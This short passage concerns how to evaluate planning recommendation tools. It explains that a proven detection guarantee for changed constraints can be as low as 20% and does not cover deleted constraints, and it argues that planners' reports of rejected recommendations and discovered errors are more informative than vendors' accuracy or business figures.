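The breakdown by type matters because an average can hide a serious weakness. Zadorojniy and colleagues prove that if d of a model's m constraints bind, their tests detect a change to one randomly chosen constraint with probability at least d/m. With 4 binding constraints out of 20, the guaranteed probability is only 20%. The proof also assumes that changing a binding constraint makes the original plan infeasible. Deleting a constraint never makes a plan infeasible, so the guarantee doesn't cover omissions.

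For a tool already in use, the most informative figures would come from the planners, who could report how often and why they reject recommendations, and how many errors they discover only after acting on a recommendation. Microsoft's accuracy on test questions and JD.com's stock figures do not measure these things.
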